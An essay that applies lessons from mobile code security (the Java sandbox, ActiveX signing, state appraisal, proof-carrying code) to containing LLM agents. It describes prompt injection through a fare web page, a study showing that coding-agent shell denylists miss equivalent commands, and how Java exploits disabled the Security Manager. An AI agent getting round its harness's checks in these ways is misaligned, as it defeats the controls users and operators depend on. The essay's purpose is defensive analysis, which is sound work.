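# Lessons from mobile code security for containing autonomous AI agents

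## Mobile code, mobile agents and LLM agents

Mobile code is code that one computer sends to another to run there. A common example is a script in a web page, which the server sends and the visitor's browser runs. The practice dates from the 1960s, when remote terminals submitted jobs to a central computer, but it became a busy research field only in the mid-1990s, as the Internet connected machines whose owners had no particular reason to trust one another. Mobile code creates two security problems. The owner of a computer needs protection from arriving code, which a stranger may have written. The code and its sender also need protection from the host, meaning the computer that runs the code and whoever controls it. A host can read the code, change it, feed it false data or decline to run it.

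LLM agents raise both problems again. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running code or calling an outside service, and reads the results. It writes code that might not be reviewed by anyone, and it often works through computers and services that its user does not own.

### Where the code runs

In *Designing Distributed Applications with Mobile Code Paradigms* (1997), Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna looked past the details of particular programming languages to where three things are located: the code for a task, the resources the task needs (such as data or a printer), and the process that executes the code. The task can run only when all three are at the same site. If a program at site A needs a result, and producing it involves a second site B, there are four ways to bring the three together.

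| Arrangement | Before | What moves | Where the code runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-server | Code and resources at B | Only a request and a result | At B | A program asks a display server to draw a rectangle |
| Remote evaluation | Code at A, resources at B | Code, from A to B | At B, executed by B | A word processor sends a PostScript file to a printer |
| Code on demand | Resources at A, code at B | Code, from B to A | At A, executed by A | A browser fetches a script with a web page |
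| Mobile agent | Code at A, some resources at B | The running program, with its code and data, from A to B | At B, where the program from A carries on | A repair program travels from one faulty network node to the next |

The paper illustrates these four designs with a chocolate cake. Louise can phone her friend Christine and ask for a cake (client-server). She can dictate a recipe for Christine to bake in Christine's kitchen (remote evaluation), or ask for Christine's recipe and bake at home (code on demand). Or she can mix the dough herself and take it to Christine's oven, in which case Louise is the mobile agent.

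Carzaniga and colleagues concede that remote evaluation looks like a special case of client-server in which the service is running code the client sends. They treat the two separately because an ordinary server offers a fixed list of operations, whereas a remote evaluator accepts anything that a full programming language can express. This is a large difference for security. Ten years later, in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna compared a service that returns a document when given its identifier with one that accepts any fragment of code and lets it read the public documents. The designer of the first service has to worry about malformed identifiers and similar abuses of the input. The designer of the second must also worry about code that ties up the server or uses it to attack other machines.

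### Applets, Telescript and Aglets

An applet is a small Java program that a web server sends to a browser, which makes it an example of code on demand. Java, from Sun Microsystems, let a running program fetch missing pieces of code over the network and link them in, and browsers soon incorporated it. Only the code travels, so an applet arrives with no state from running elsewhere. JavaScript, a different language despite its name, later replaced applets for most uses in web pages, and it also involves sending only code from the server to the browser.

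General Magic released Telescript, the first mobile agent system, in 1994. When an agent executed the language's "go" instruction, the Telescript engine suspended the agent, packed up its code and current state, and sent both to another computer, where the agent resumed at the next instruction. White (1996) argues for this approach in *Mobile Agent White Paper* by counting the messages needed to delete old files from a remote server. A user's computer makes one call to list the files and one for each of the n files it deletes. Each call takes a request and a reply, so the total is 2(n + 1) messages. An agent that travels to the server and deletes the files there needs one message, however many files there are. The reduction was considerable on the slow telephone and wireless links of the time, and a handheld device could disconnect while its agent worked. Telescript also gave each agent a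 permit, which could cap its lifetime, its size and the amount of computation it used.

Aglets, from IBM Japan, brought mobile agents to Java. An aglet carried its code and the values of its variables, but not its exact position in the program, so it had to restart on arrival and use the saved values to continue its work. Researchers call this weak mobility, and they call Telescript's approach strong mobility. Neither system led to wide use of mobile agents, and security was one of the main reasons.

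The usual example of such agents' work was booking travel. In White's version, a businessman named Chris gives a trip-planning application his dates, choice of airline and credit card number. The application creates an agent, which travels to the airline's computer and meets a resident agent that sells tickets. The resident agent checks that the visitor represents the person named on the card, books the flight and gives the visitor a confirmation number to take back. Before leaving, Chris's agent creates a second agent, which stays inactive on the airline's computer until the day of the trip. It then checks the flight every hour and returns to report any delay.

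*Security for Mobile Agents* (1996), by Farmer, Guttman and Swarup of the MITRE Corporation, presents a harder version. A travel agency writes the agent, and a customer sends it out to compare fares. It queries the flight database on United's server, stores the results, and does the same on American's server. It then chooses an airline and goes to that airline's server to reserve the seats. The agent therefore carries one competitor's prices onto the other's machine. Farmer and colleagues consider this typical, since the participants in many of the most natural uses of mobile agents cannot be expected to trust one another. They also differ from White on payment. An airline's host can read any card number the agent can use there, so their agent only reserves the seats, and the customer pays separately.

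### Who attacks whom

In *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) classify threats by attacker and target. Their model consists of an agent and the platform it runs on. An agent starts from a home platform, which is normally its most trusted one.

An agent can attack a platform by posing as another agent to use services it has no right to, reading data without permission, or using so much computing time that the platform stops serving anyone else. A badly written agent can overuse computing time in this way by accident.

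A platform can attack an agent by pretending to be a different platform, delaying or ignoring the agent's requests, watching every instruction the agent executes, or altering what the agent carries. Jansen and Karygiannis mention a platform that changes a "sell" message into a "buy" message. Even without reading any messages, a platform that sees someone's agent talking to a travel agent can infer that the person will soon be away from home, which a burglar could use.

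An agent can attack another agent on the same platform. It might impersonate a well-known shop to collect card numbers, flood its victim with messages, or later deny that a transaction took place.

The remaining category covers all outsiders who attack the agent system: agents and platforms at other sites, and ordinary intruders who break into the underlying operating system. For example, someone who intercepts an agent in transit can copy it and replay its purchase order several times.

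NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's guide on 1 August 2018 because, according to the withdrawal notice, current technology is far more complex than what the guide covered. The guide's classification is less dated than the technology it describes, since it depends only on who the parties are and which of them is hostile.

### Reference monitors and trusted computing bases

Defences against these attacks draw on two older ideas from operating-system security. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program, and allows only what the rules permit for the person the program is running for. It must meet three conditions. The first is that other programs cannot alter it. The second is that every access passes through it; any programs that are exempt become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. The third is that it is small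 enough for people to analyse completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, uses the term "security kernel" for the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is wider, comprising all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. NIST's current glossary describes it as the totality of mechanisms that enforce a security policy. "Trusted" means that a fault in the component can break the guarantee, so engineers try to keep the base small.

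The two problems of mobile code differ in who controls the components they depend on. A host protects itself against an applet with its own browser, operating system and processor, but a mobile agent that needs faithful execution relies on the same kinds of component in someone else's computer, so it has little protection against the host.

### The parts of an LLM agent

An LLM agent usually has four parts. The model takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompts, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. A sandbox limits what the agent's code can read, change or contact. However, *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' working state, calls sandboxing an optional safety feature. Tool servers are services, often run by other companies, that supply data or take actions. Many harnesses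 reach them through the Model Context Protocol, which standardizes how applications offer tools and data to agents (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026).

*SafeHarness* (2026) describes the loop that connects these parts. At step k, the harness gives the model M a context cₖ containing the instructions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a response rₖ = M(cₖ). If the response contains a tool call, the harness executes it, puts the result into the next context, cₖ₊₁, and repeats the loop.

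Because the model accesses nothing directly, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats its reply as a request, which the harness may refuse. This puts the harness in the position of a reference monitor, but not every harness works as one. If a harness approves a shell command and then runs it without a sandbox, it cannot control which files the command opens, and those accesses bypass the check. A sandbox alone is not enough either, because *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a correctly isolated process can still do unauthorized damage inside its own workspace.

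The trusted computing base of an LLM agent can exclude the model. *L3M* (2026) is a harness whose designers proved theorems about what its tool calls can do. They still have to trust the proof checker and its compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, four utility programs, a bundle of certificates and the model provider's interface. They do not trust the model, because they assume that an attacker controls some of the text it reads and that it does whatever this text says. *Agentao* (2026) treats the model as unreliable rather than malicious, but has a similar trust boundary. It trusts the host application and the enforcement mechanism, but not tool outputs or the model's plans.

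Each part may have a different owner. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides responsibility among model developers, deployers who offer agents to users, suppliers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants, and users. A programmer might run a coding agent's harness on a laptop while the model runs on its developer's servers and the tool servers run elsewhere. Or one company may operate nearly everything. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes its Managed Agents service, in which users define the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the agent, with the harness separate from the sandbox and the sandbox kept away from credentials. A user of such a service is in a position similar to that of a mobile agent's owner in 1996, since the work happens on a machine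 that another party controls.

### The same flight today

Suppose Chris now asks an LLM agent to find and book the cheapest flight to Boston. The harness sends his request to the model's server and gets a reply, then requests fares from two airlines' tool servers. These exchanges are all client-server. The model then writes a short program to compare the fares with baggage fees included. The harness sends the program to the sandbox, which already holds the fare data, and the sandbox runs it and returns a ranking. This is remote evaluation. One airline's tool server also sends back an interactive seat map with code for the application on Chris's screen to run, which is code on demand. Finally, the harness calls a booking tool with Chris's payment details.

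No running program suspends itself and resumes on an airline's computer. Most LLM agents do not move in this sense, although their requests, their generated code and the results do. American's server therefore never holds the agent's record of United's fares and cannot rewrite it. American can, however, supply text for the model to read.

That matters because the main difference between the two kinds of agent is that a 1990s programmer finished an agent's code before sending it out. The programmer could sign the code, any host could check the signature, and a reader could in principle work out everything the program might do. Farmer and colleagues warn that an agent can turn malicious when a host corrupts its state, and data gathered on the way did affect which branch the program took, but every branch was in the code from the start.

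No such inventory exists for an LLM agent. Its harness and model may stay exactly as their makers shipped them, but the next action depends on cₖ, which contains fare pages, customer reviews and tool results written by people Chris doesn't know. If a fare page tells travellers to send their passport details to a certain address before booking, the model may take that as an instruction, and the signature on the harness would still be valid. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Only NIST's catch-all category for outsiders comes close to covering it, and the fit is loose because the attacker never has to break into a platform or send an agent anywhere.

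## Permission checks inside the language runtime: the Java sandbox

An applet in a mid-1990s browser ran with the rights of the person who opened the page. The operating system let that person read their own files, so it let the applet read them too. Language designers therefore put a reference monitor inside the runtime, the software that loads and runs a program. Downloaded code can act only through the runtime, which can treat it differently from the browser's own code.

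### Safe-Tcl

Tcl is a scripting language in which every action is a command, so whoever controls the interpreter's list of commands controls what a script can do. Nathaniel Borenstein and Marshall Rose used this property to run programs that arrived by email. *Safe Tcl* (Levy and Ousterhout, 1995) describes and generalizes their extension, which kept two interpreters in one application. The arriving script ran in an interpreter that had no commands for opening files or starting other programs. The second interpreter had all the commands, and the application's author could use it to build limited versions of the missing ones and offer them to the script.

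Levy and Ousterhout, then at Sun, let one application run many restricted interpreters at once, so that it could host scripts that needed protection from each other. They used the term "alias" for a command that is available in one interpreter but carried out by another. An alias works much like a system call, which an ordinary program uses to have the operating system's kernel do something the program may not do itself.

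A guide from the Tcl developers explains how Safe-Tcl restricts the "file" command. Some of the command's operations inspect the disk, while others only manipulate names as text, such as finding the extension in "notes.txt". Safe-Tcl replaces the whole command with an alias of the same name, which accepts four text operations and returns an error for anything else. The alias will therefore reject any file operation added in a later version of Tcl until someone permits it.

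The guide also advises against adding special cases to the C code behind each command, because this scatters the policy and makes it hard to analyse, whereas aliases keep the whole policy in one place.

Safe-Tcl still ships with Tcl. According to the manual page for the *safe* package, a restricted script gets tokens instead of real directory names, and the trusted interpreter translates them when the script loads a file. The package does not try to completely prevent scripts from using up the processor or filling the screen, because its developers consider these attacks less serious than theft or corruption of data.

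### How Java checked an applet

Java was a larger language with a larger library, and its sandbox combined more than a dozen mechanisms. The main ones included the bytecode verifier, the class loaders and the Security Manager.

The first check was the bytecode verifier. A Java compiler turns a program into bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine that the runtime carries out on a real one. An attacker can write bytecode by hand, so the verifier examines it before it runs and rejects code that breaks Java's type rules, for example by treating a number as a memory address. Some violations show up only when the program runs. Java lets a program pass an array of strings to a method that expects an array of arbitrary objects, and the method might then try to store a date in it. The runtime has to check each such store as it happens, so its checks must be correct as well as the verifier's.

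A class is Java's basic unit of code, and class loaders bring classes into the running program one at a time. They record where each class came from and keep classes from different sources apart, so an applet cannot replace another site's class by reusing its name.

The Security Manager made the access decisions, using rules the browser supplied. Before a library method did something sensitive, such as opening a file, it called the Security Manager, which either returned normally or stopped the operation with an exception. *Java Security*, a Princeton University study (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996), describes the Security Manager as an intended reference monitor that relied on Java's type system for protection against tampering. It shared memory with the applets it controlled. This made checks fast, because the processor did not have to switch between memory areas, but a hole in the type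 system could expose the monitor. Java kept the current Security Manager in a private field, and if that field was empty, Java made no permission checks.

In Java 1.0, applets could not access the user's files, while code already on the machine could do anything. According to *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, this distinction became too coarse as the library grew to include database connections and other powerful features. Signed applets had meanwhile given some remote code the same access as local code. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, in *Extensible Security Architectures for Java*, analysed three ways to go beyond a single restrictive policy. Java 1.2 then treated all application code as untrusted by default and let users grant each body of code its own permissions.

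That change required a way to decide which code's permissions apply to a request. The class that opens a file almost always belongs to Java's own library, which has every permission, so checking that class alone would not identify the code that requested the file. Java therefore used stack inspection, which checks the permissions of all the code on the call stack, the runtime's record of which method called which. If the calls, latest first, belong to code with permission sets P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, the request succeeds only if the required permission is in P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

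### Reading a font file

This rule is sometimes too strict. Sun's guide *API for Privileged Blocks* gives the example of a program that has no permission to read font files but needs a trusted system utility to display a document. The utility must read the fonts, but under plain stack inspection it would fail because the program that called it is also on the stack.

Java's solution is a method called doPrivileged, with which a trusted class takes responsibility for an operation. When the check reaches the caller that used doPrivileged, it tests that caller's permission and goes no further. If the caller is number k on the stack, the request needs to be only in P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ. Suppose the program is an applet that calls a trusted font library:

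| Code on the call stack, latest call first | May it read the font file? | Ordinary call | Library uses doPrivileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java's file-reading class | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Font library | Yes | Passes | Passes, and the check ends |
| Applet | No | Fails, and Java throws an exception | Java does not examine it |

The applet cannot pass the check by calling doPrivileged directly. According to the documentation for *AccessController*, the class that implements these checks, the code that calls doPrivileged must hold the permission, and the applet does not.

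The font library is now responsible for protection that the Security Manager used to provide. It should choose the font file itself, because if it opens any path the applet supplies, the applet can use it to read the user's letters. The library would then be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Even an error message can reveal information about a file the applet isn't allowed to read, so a coding rule from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University warns developers to consider what the exceptions from a privileged block reveal.

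### The flaws found at Princeton

Dean and colleagues examined the earliest versions of this design, in Sun's HotJava browser and Netscape Navigator 2.0, before Java had per-program permissions. They found violations of all three conditions a reference monitor must meet.

HotJava did not check permissions for some kinds of access. Applets could read the user's environment variables, which can reveal the login name and the installed software. They could also accept incoming network connections, although HotJava's default rule allowed them to communicate only with the server they came from.

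Other checks relied on information from the attacker. Netscape enforced the rule that an applet could connect only to its originating server by looking up the network addresses of the machine the applet tried to contact. The attacker's name server could supply the answer and make a forbidden machine look like a permitted one. An applet could then reach computers behind the user's firewall, and the Princeton group built a working demonstration. An applet could also leak data by putting a message into the name it looked up. In HotJava this worked even with the security mode set to "no network access".

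HotJava also kept the addresses of its proxy servers, the machines through which a browser can route its traffic, in variables that any applet could change, so an attacker could redirect everything the user fetched from the web. Parts of early Java were written in C, which Java's type rules did not protect, and overlong input to some of that code could overwrite memory and give an attacker control.

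Sun and Netscape patched individual bugs, but Dean and colleagues blamed the system's design. HotJava's access controls were improvised, and the library's safety depended on many components all being correct. Dean and colleagues recalled an earlier attempt to build a secure subset of Fortran, which failed because its designers misjudged a single construct. The following year, *Java Security* (Balfanz, Felten and colleagues, 1997) extended the review to Microsoft's Internet Explorer and again reported a significant number of flaws across the browsers.

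### What later exploits had in common

Twenty years of patches did not stop Java exploits from appearing. To find out why, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public exploits for *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016). The exploits' vulnerability identifiers, where available, ran from 2003 to 2013. The researchers ran each exploit in an isolated environment, discarded those that did not work, cut the rest down to the essential code and merged duplicates, which left 61 unique working exploits. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, often by switching off the Security Manager. Three disclosed information and two made the system unavailable.

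The researchers identified nine recurring weaknesses. Most exploits used several, so the counts add up to more than 61.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Use of restricted classes | Untrusted code reaches internal library classes meant only for Java itself | 32 |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | A class loader returns a class the code may not have | 31 |
| Definition of privileged classes | Untrusted code gets its own class accepted with full permissions | 31 |
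| Reflection | Features for inspecting a running program expose private fields and methods | 28 |
| Confused deputies | A trusted class makes a call on behalf of untrusted code | 22 |
| Caller sensitivity | A method decides what to allow by looking only at its immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles | A newer alternative to reflection exposes private parts of classes | 21 |
| Serialization and type confusion | Java rebuilds a stored object in a forbidden state, or mistakes one type for another | 9 |
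| Privileged code execution | Attacker-chosen code passes every permission check | 7 |

The exploits used these weaknesses in three ways. Twenty-eight (46%) needed only one flaw. Another 31 (51%) were restricted-class attacks, which typically obtained an internal class, gained access to its methods and then called them. The remaining two (3%) broke the rules that keep fields private in order to disable the checks.

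Caller-sensitive methods explain much of the second group. For speed or convenience, these methods checked only their direct caller instead of inspecting the full stack. If an attacker could get any trusted class to make the call, the method skipped its check. Holzinger and colleagues calculate that changing or replacing a few such methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits. Only four exploits abused classes that raised their privileges explicitly, as the font library does. The researchers suggest that explicit elevation is easier to control because the programmer has to ask for it, though they call for further study.

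The percentages describe published exploits and are weak evidence of how often criminals used each technique. Security Explorations, a single research company, supplied 52 of the original 87 exploits. But the sample is broad enough that one careless programmer is unlikely to explain the flaws. Holzinger and colleagues also found that vendors often fixed one hole without addressing its cause, so an attacker could replace the part of an exploit that the patch broke with a similar one and keep the rest.

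*Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (Coker et al., 2015) found that benign open-source programs left much of the Security Manager's flexibility unused and that their developers often misunderstood it. Exploits behaved differently, for instance by changing the Security Manager while the program was running. Coker and colleagues proposed two restrictions, one on such changes and one on gaining privileges, and showed that they could block Java 7 exploits without breaking benign programs.

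### Why Java dropped the Security Manager

By 2021, browsers no longer ran the applets that had justified the Security Manager. OpenJDK proposed removing it in JEP 411, and most of the reasons given there are about the effort of using it with ordinary applications.

The Security Manager's permissions were brittle because a developer could not allow everything except a particular operation. Enabling the Security Manager activated every check, so a developer who wanted only to confine an application's file reading to one directory also had to find and grant the permissions for writing files, opening connections and everything else the application did.

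Libraries made it harder to decide which permissions to grant. Because stack inspection examines every caller, an application needed all the permissions of the libraries it used, unless those libraries called doPrivileged in the right places. Many developers found it easier to grant all permissions, which defeated the purpose of the sandbox.

The checks had also spread as the library grew. Java 1.0 had eight core packages, so its developers could reasonably review each sensitive method. By the time Mullan and Buckley wrote *JEP 486*, over 1,000 methods had to check for permission and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. Even getting the local time could require raised privileges, because Java reads an internal time-zone file to find it. Every change to these methods needed a security review. The Tcl guide had warned about the same problem, but in Java it was on a much larger scale.

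The Security Manager performed poorly enough that Java left it off by default for programs started from the command line, and few people turned it on. OpenJDK names the search engine Elasticsearch as one of the few applications that shipped with their own policy files. Mullan and Buckley report that most users who enabled the Security Manager granted their code every permission. It also did not address most current threats. By OpenJDK's count, it could do nothing about 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list.

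Java 17 began warning users about the Security Manager in 2021, and the warnings drew hardly any discussion. Java Development Kit (JDK) 24, released in 2025, permanently disabled the Security Manager. Trying to enable it now produces an error, but JDK 24 kept a non-functional version of its programming interface so that old libraries would still run. JDK 26 removed the applet interface, as OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024) had proposed. For applications that need a sandbox, Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system controls, which all act from outside the Java runtime.

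### The case for keeping it as one layer

A container cannot replace everything the Security Manager offered, because it limits a whole process, whereas Java 1.2 could give two libraries in the same process different permissions. For example, a server might use one library to decode pictures and another to query a database. The container has to permit the database connection, so a flaw in the picture decoder may let an attacker use that connection too. The Security Manager could in principle deny network access to the decoder alone. Java 1.2's designers wanted to limit damage in this way, and a layer of defense can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker sometimes gets past it.

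OpenJDK considered leaving the mechanism unchanged, improving it, or keeping only the hooks that let an application intercept sensitive calls. It rejected all three because each would have preserved most of the maintenance work for very few users.

The decision to drop Java's Security Manager seems sound. Its permission checks often failed completely against hostile code, leaving the attacker with all the authority of the process, so a careful operator needed an outer boundary anyway. The case for the checks is stronger against accidental flaws in trusted code, but they helped only where somebody had written a precise policy, and hardly anyone did. Organizations that had done this work, as Elasticsearch's developers had, lost real protection, while everyone else had been bearing the overhead of checks that were switched off.

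### Command filters in LLM agents

Many LLM agents work through a shell, a text interface where typed commands start programs. Their harnesses commonly block commands on a denylist, run those on an allowlist, and send the rest to the user or another model for approval. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) cites a figure that users approve 93% of the requests they see, so the denylist matters more than this arrangement suggests.

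Chen and Lin tested how well such denylists work. They gathered 1,709 of them, containing 13,332 rules, from public projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. For each list, they inferred which file operations its author wanted to block. For example, a list that forbids several common ways of displaying a password file is evidently meant to keep that file from being read. Chen and Lin then had a language model propose other commands with the same effect as the forbidden ones, and ran each one in a sandbox to see whether it worked.

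Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted it missed at least one command that could perform it. The lists more often missed obscure commands, which their authors may not have known existed. They also missed versatile commands, which an author might leave available for their legitimate uses. Short public guides to the commands often described the overlooked abilities. Closing the gaps for reading files would take 217 more commands on average. Even the list built into one mode of Claude Code omitted a standard utility that can run arbitrary code. Chen and Lin reported this omission to Anthropic.

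These figures are a lower bound for the seven file operations tested, because the language model will not have generated every alternative. They also assume an attacker who knows the denylist and can dictate the agent's commands, for example through prompt injection. A denylist may still catch an agent that runs the usual deletion command by mistake, but it is a poor defence against someone looking for a way around it.

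A shell denylist compares poorly with the older systems. The restricted Tcl interpreter contains a known set of commands, and the "file" alias rejects every operation its author did not list, whereas a shell denylist permits anything its author did not anticipate. The Security Manager had faults, but it checked permissions when a program tried to open a file, regardless of how the program reached that point. A denylist checks only the text of a command before it runs, and many different commands can open the same file. A harness could follow Safe-Tcl more closely by withholding the shell and offering a few narrow tools, but this would make a coding agent much less useful.

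Some harnesses instead run model-written Python code inside their own process. Chen and Lin's study does not cover this arrangement, but Java's history is directly relevant. The generated code shares memory with the harness, including any credentials the harness holds and the functions that check the agent's actions. Attackers reached Java's Security Manager even though Java had a verifier and enforced private fields. Python treats private fields as a convention, and its reflection lets code inspect and alter most objects around it. Blocking particular function names or imports leaves the same kind of gap as a command denylist. It is safer for the harness to send the code to a separate process that holds no credentials and let the operating system enforce the limits.

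## Signatures, state checks and proofs that travel with code

Java's permission checks acted on an applet while it ran. A host can also use evidence that arrives with a program to decide whether to run it. A digital signature identifies who vouched for the code. A state check looks for signs that someone has corrupted the data an agent carries. A proof establishes that the code obeys a stated rule.

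### What a signature establishes

To sign a program, its publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and encrypts the hash with a private key. The publisher attaches the encrypted hash to the program, along with a certificate in which a company such as VeriSign vouches that the matching public key belongs to the named publisher. The recipient recomputes the hash, decrypts the attached one with the public key, and compares the two. If they match, the holder of the private key signed exactly this program.

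An author's signature does not mean the program is safe. Jansen and Karygiannis compare it to the shrink wrap on boxed software, which leaves the maker's disclaimers in force. A signature can mean more if the signer has reviewed the code, and they suggest that a site's security administrator could sign only approved programs. They also warn, based on experience with evaluating trusted computers, that good security reviews are hard to get quickly.

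### ActiveX and Authenticode

ActiveX, which Microsoft introduced in 1996, let a web page include a "control", a program that Internet Explorer downloaded and ran inside the browser's memory. A control written in native machine code had no sandbox. According to *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book on web security, an installed control had unrestricted access to the computer.

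Microsoft relied on signatures instead. In August 1996, it launched a signing system called Authenticode with VeriSign, promising that users would know where software came from and that nobody had altered it in transit (Microsoft, 1996). By default, Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned controls. For signed controls, it identified the publisher and let the user decide.

Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, had already written a control called Exploder, which waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer if the hardware allowed it. On 23 August he signed it with a VeriSign certificate for individual publishers. In *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996), Microsoft conceded that Authenticode "doesn't verify that software is free of bugs and malicious intent", but argued that publishers would behave better if users could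 trace them. VeriSign revoked the certificate after several weeks. Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates, so Exploder kept working until people installed the next version.

Supporters of ActiveX thought the revocation showed the system working, but McLain had been open about what the control did. A thief would have left VeriSign much less evidence.

In January 1997, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, used an ActiveX control to demonstrate a theft on television. The control looked for the finance program Quicken and added a transfer to the user's list of pending payments. According to a post to the Bugtraq mailing list, the bank would execute the transfer the next time the user sent off the list with a valid PIN and transaction number. The control was unsigned, but Wingfield (1997), in *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, reported that users who were lazy or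 frustrated with the warnings could easily accept it. A Microsoft manager responded that people should not run anonymous code. That advice would have stopped this control but not McLain's, which was signed.

Tracing the publisher could also lead to the wrong party. According to O'Reilly's book, if an attacker exploited a bug in an honest company's control, the computer's logs would point to that company. VeriSign also issued certificates in Microsoft's name that did not belong to Microsoft. Internet Explorer would display a warning before running anything signed with them, but Microsoft acknowledged that even a security-conscious user might agree to run it.

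McGraw and Felten (1999), in *Securing Java*, objected to asking users for instant security decisions. They wrote that, given a choice between dancing pigs and security, "users will pick dancing pigs every ...". Approving a single hostile control could expose the computer to later attacks, because the control could rewrite its security settings. McGraw and Felten preferred Java's combination of signatures with access control. For example, an administrator's signature could allow an applet to write to one company database while the sandbox still blocked everything else.

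Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015. *A break from the past, part 2* (Microsoft, 2015) explains that newer web standards had greatly reduced the need for it, and lists security as one of several benefits of removing old features. Microsoft Office kept ActiveX but asked users before enabling controls. In *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365*, Patel (2025) announced that Word, Excel and two other Office programs would block controls without asking, because attackers could use social engineering to get past the prompt.

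### Checking the data an agent carries

An author's signature on a mobile agent covers its code, but the agent's data changes as it travels. Farmer and colleagues describe an agent that visits an untrusted machine, lists the programs running there and reports them to its home machine. If the agent stores the two machines' addresses as ordinary data, the untrusted machine can swap them and restart the agent. The agent then returns home, lists the programs running there and reports them to the untrusted machine. The signature remains valid because the code hasn't changed.

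Farmer, Guttman and Swarup proposed state appraisal to detect this kind of corruption. The agent's author and owner each write an appraisal function, which tests the agent's data, and sign it so that any change can be detected. When the agent arrives, its new host runs these functions and combines the results with its own policy to decide the agent's privileges. An agent whose data violates an invariant, a condition that should always hold, can be left with no privileges, while one that fails a lesser condition might lose only some. In this example, an invariant could require the reporting address to be the home machine's.

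The airline example shows the limits of the method. Suppose that United quotes $310 and American $340, and American's host changes the stored United fare to $390. An appraisal function can require fares to be positive and below $2,000. It can also require the number of seats to stay at two, which would stop another attack that Farmer and colleagues describe, in which one airline raises the number to 100 so that the agent fills a rival's cheap flight. But $310 and $390 both pass, so the function assigns the same privileges to the altered state as to the original. The author cannot require the exact fare because the agent's job is to find it.

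Farmer and colleagues recommend choosing the flight on a neutral host, such as the travel agency's. They also suggest encrypting collected data so that only the sender can read it, which prevents later hosts from changing it to a value they prefer.

A harness can apply similar tests to an LLM agent, for example by comparing the number of passengers in a booking with the user's request. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the corruption of such stored information among the recurring security failures of agents. Tests of these notes have the same limit. They can reject a badly formed note, but they can miss a false note that Chris prefers American Airlines, because it is as plausible as a fare of $390.

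### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a host could accept code without trusting its author. Applications can run faster if they install some of their own code in the kernel, the part of an operating system that has complete control of the machine, but a fault in that code can bring down the whole computer. In Necula and Lee's method, called proof-carrying code, the producer supplies a proof that the code is safe and the host checks the proof.

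The host begins by publishing a safety policy. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, a kernel keeps a table with an entry for each process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. A process may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Let a be the tag's address, and let rd(x) and wr(x) mean that address x is safe to read or write. In simplified form, the kernel guarantees this precondition when it calls the code:

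rd(a) ∧ rd(a + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(a + 8))

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies".

The next step is to work out what must be true for the code to run safely. A program called a verification-condition generator goes backwards through the instructions. An instruction that reads from x adds the requirement rd(x), and one that writes to x adds wr(x). At a branch, the generator includes the requirements of each path under the condition that leads to it. For a program that adds one to the data word if the tag permits, the result is:

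rd(a + 8) ∧ rd(a) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(a + 8))

The producer must prove that the precondition implies this verification condition for all contents of the registers and memory. The proof is easy here because the parts match. If the programmer had forgotten to test the tag, the last part would be wr(a + 8) alone, and no valid proof would exist because the precondition does not allow writing when the tag is zero.

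The host recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks each step of the proof against published rules. If an attacker has changed the code, the condition will usually be different and the proof will not match it. Changed code that passes the check still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C, took 1.4 milliseconds on this example, and needed no secret keys or outside authority.

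### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small program that examines each arriving network packet and decides whether an application should receive it. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in assembly language for a DEC Alpha computer. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. A filter could not modify reserved registers, and it could branch only forwards, which guaranteed that it would finish.

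| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Internet Protocol (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The theorem prover produced a proof in five to ten seconds when it ran without help. Sometimes it got stuck, and a programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic.

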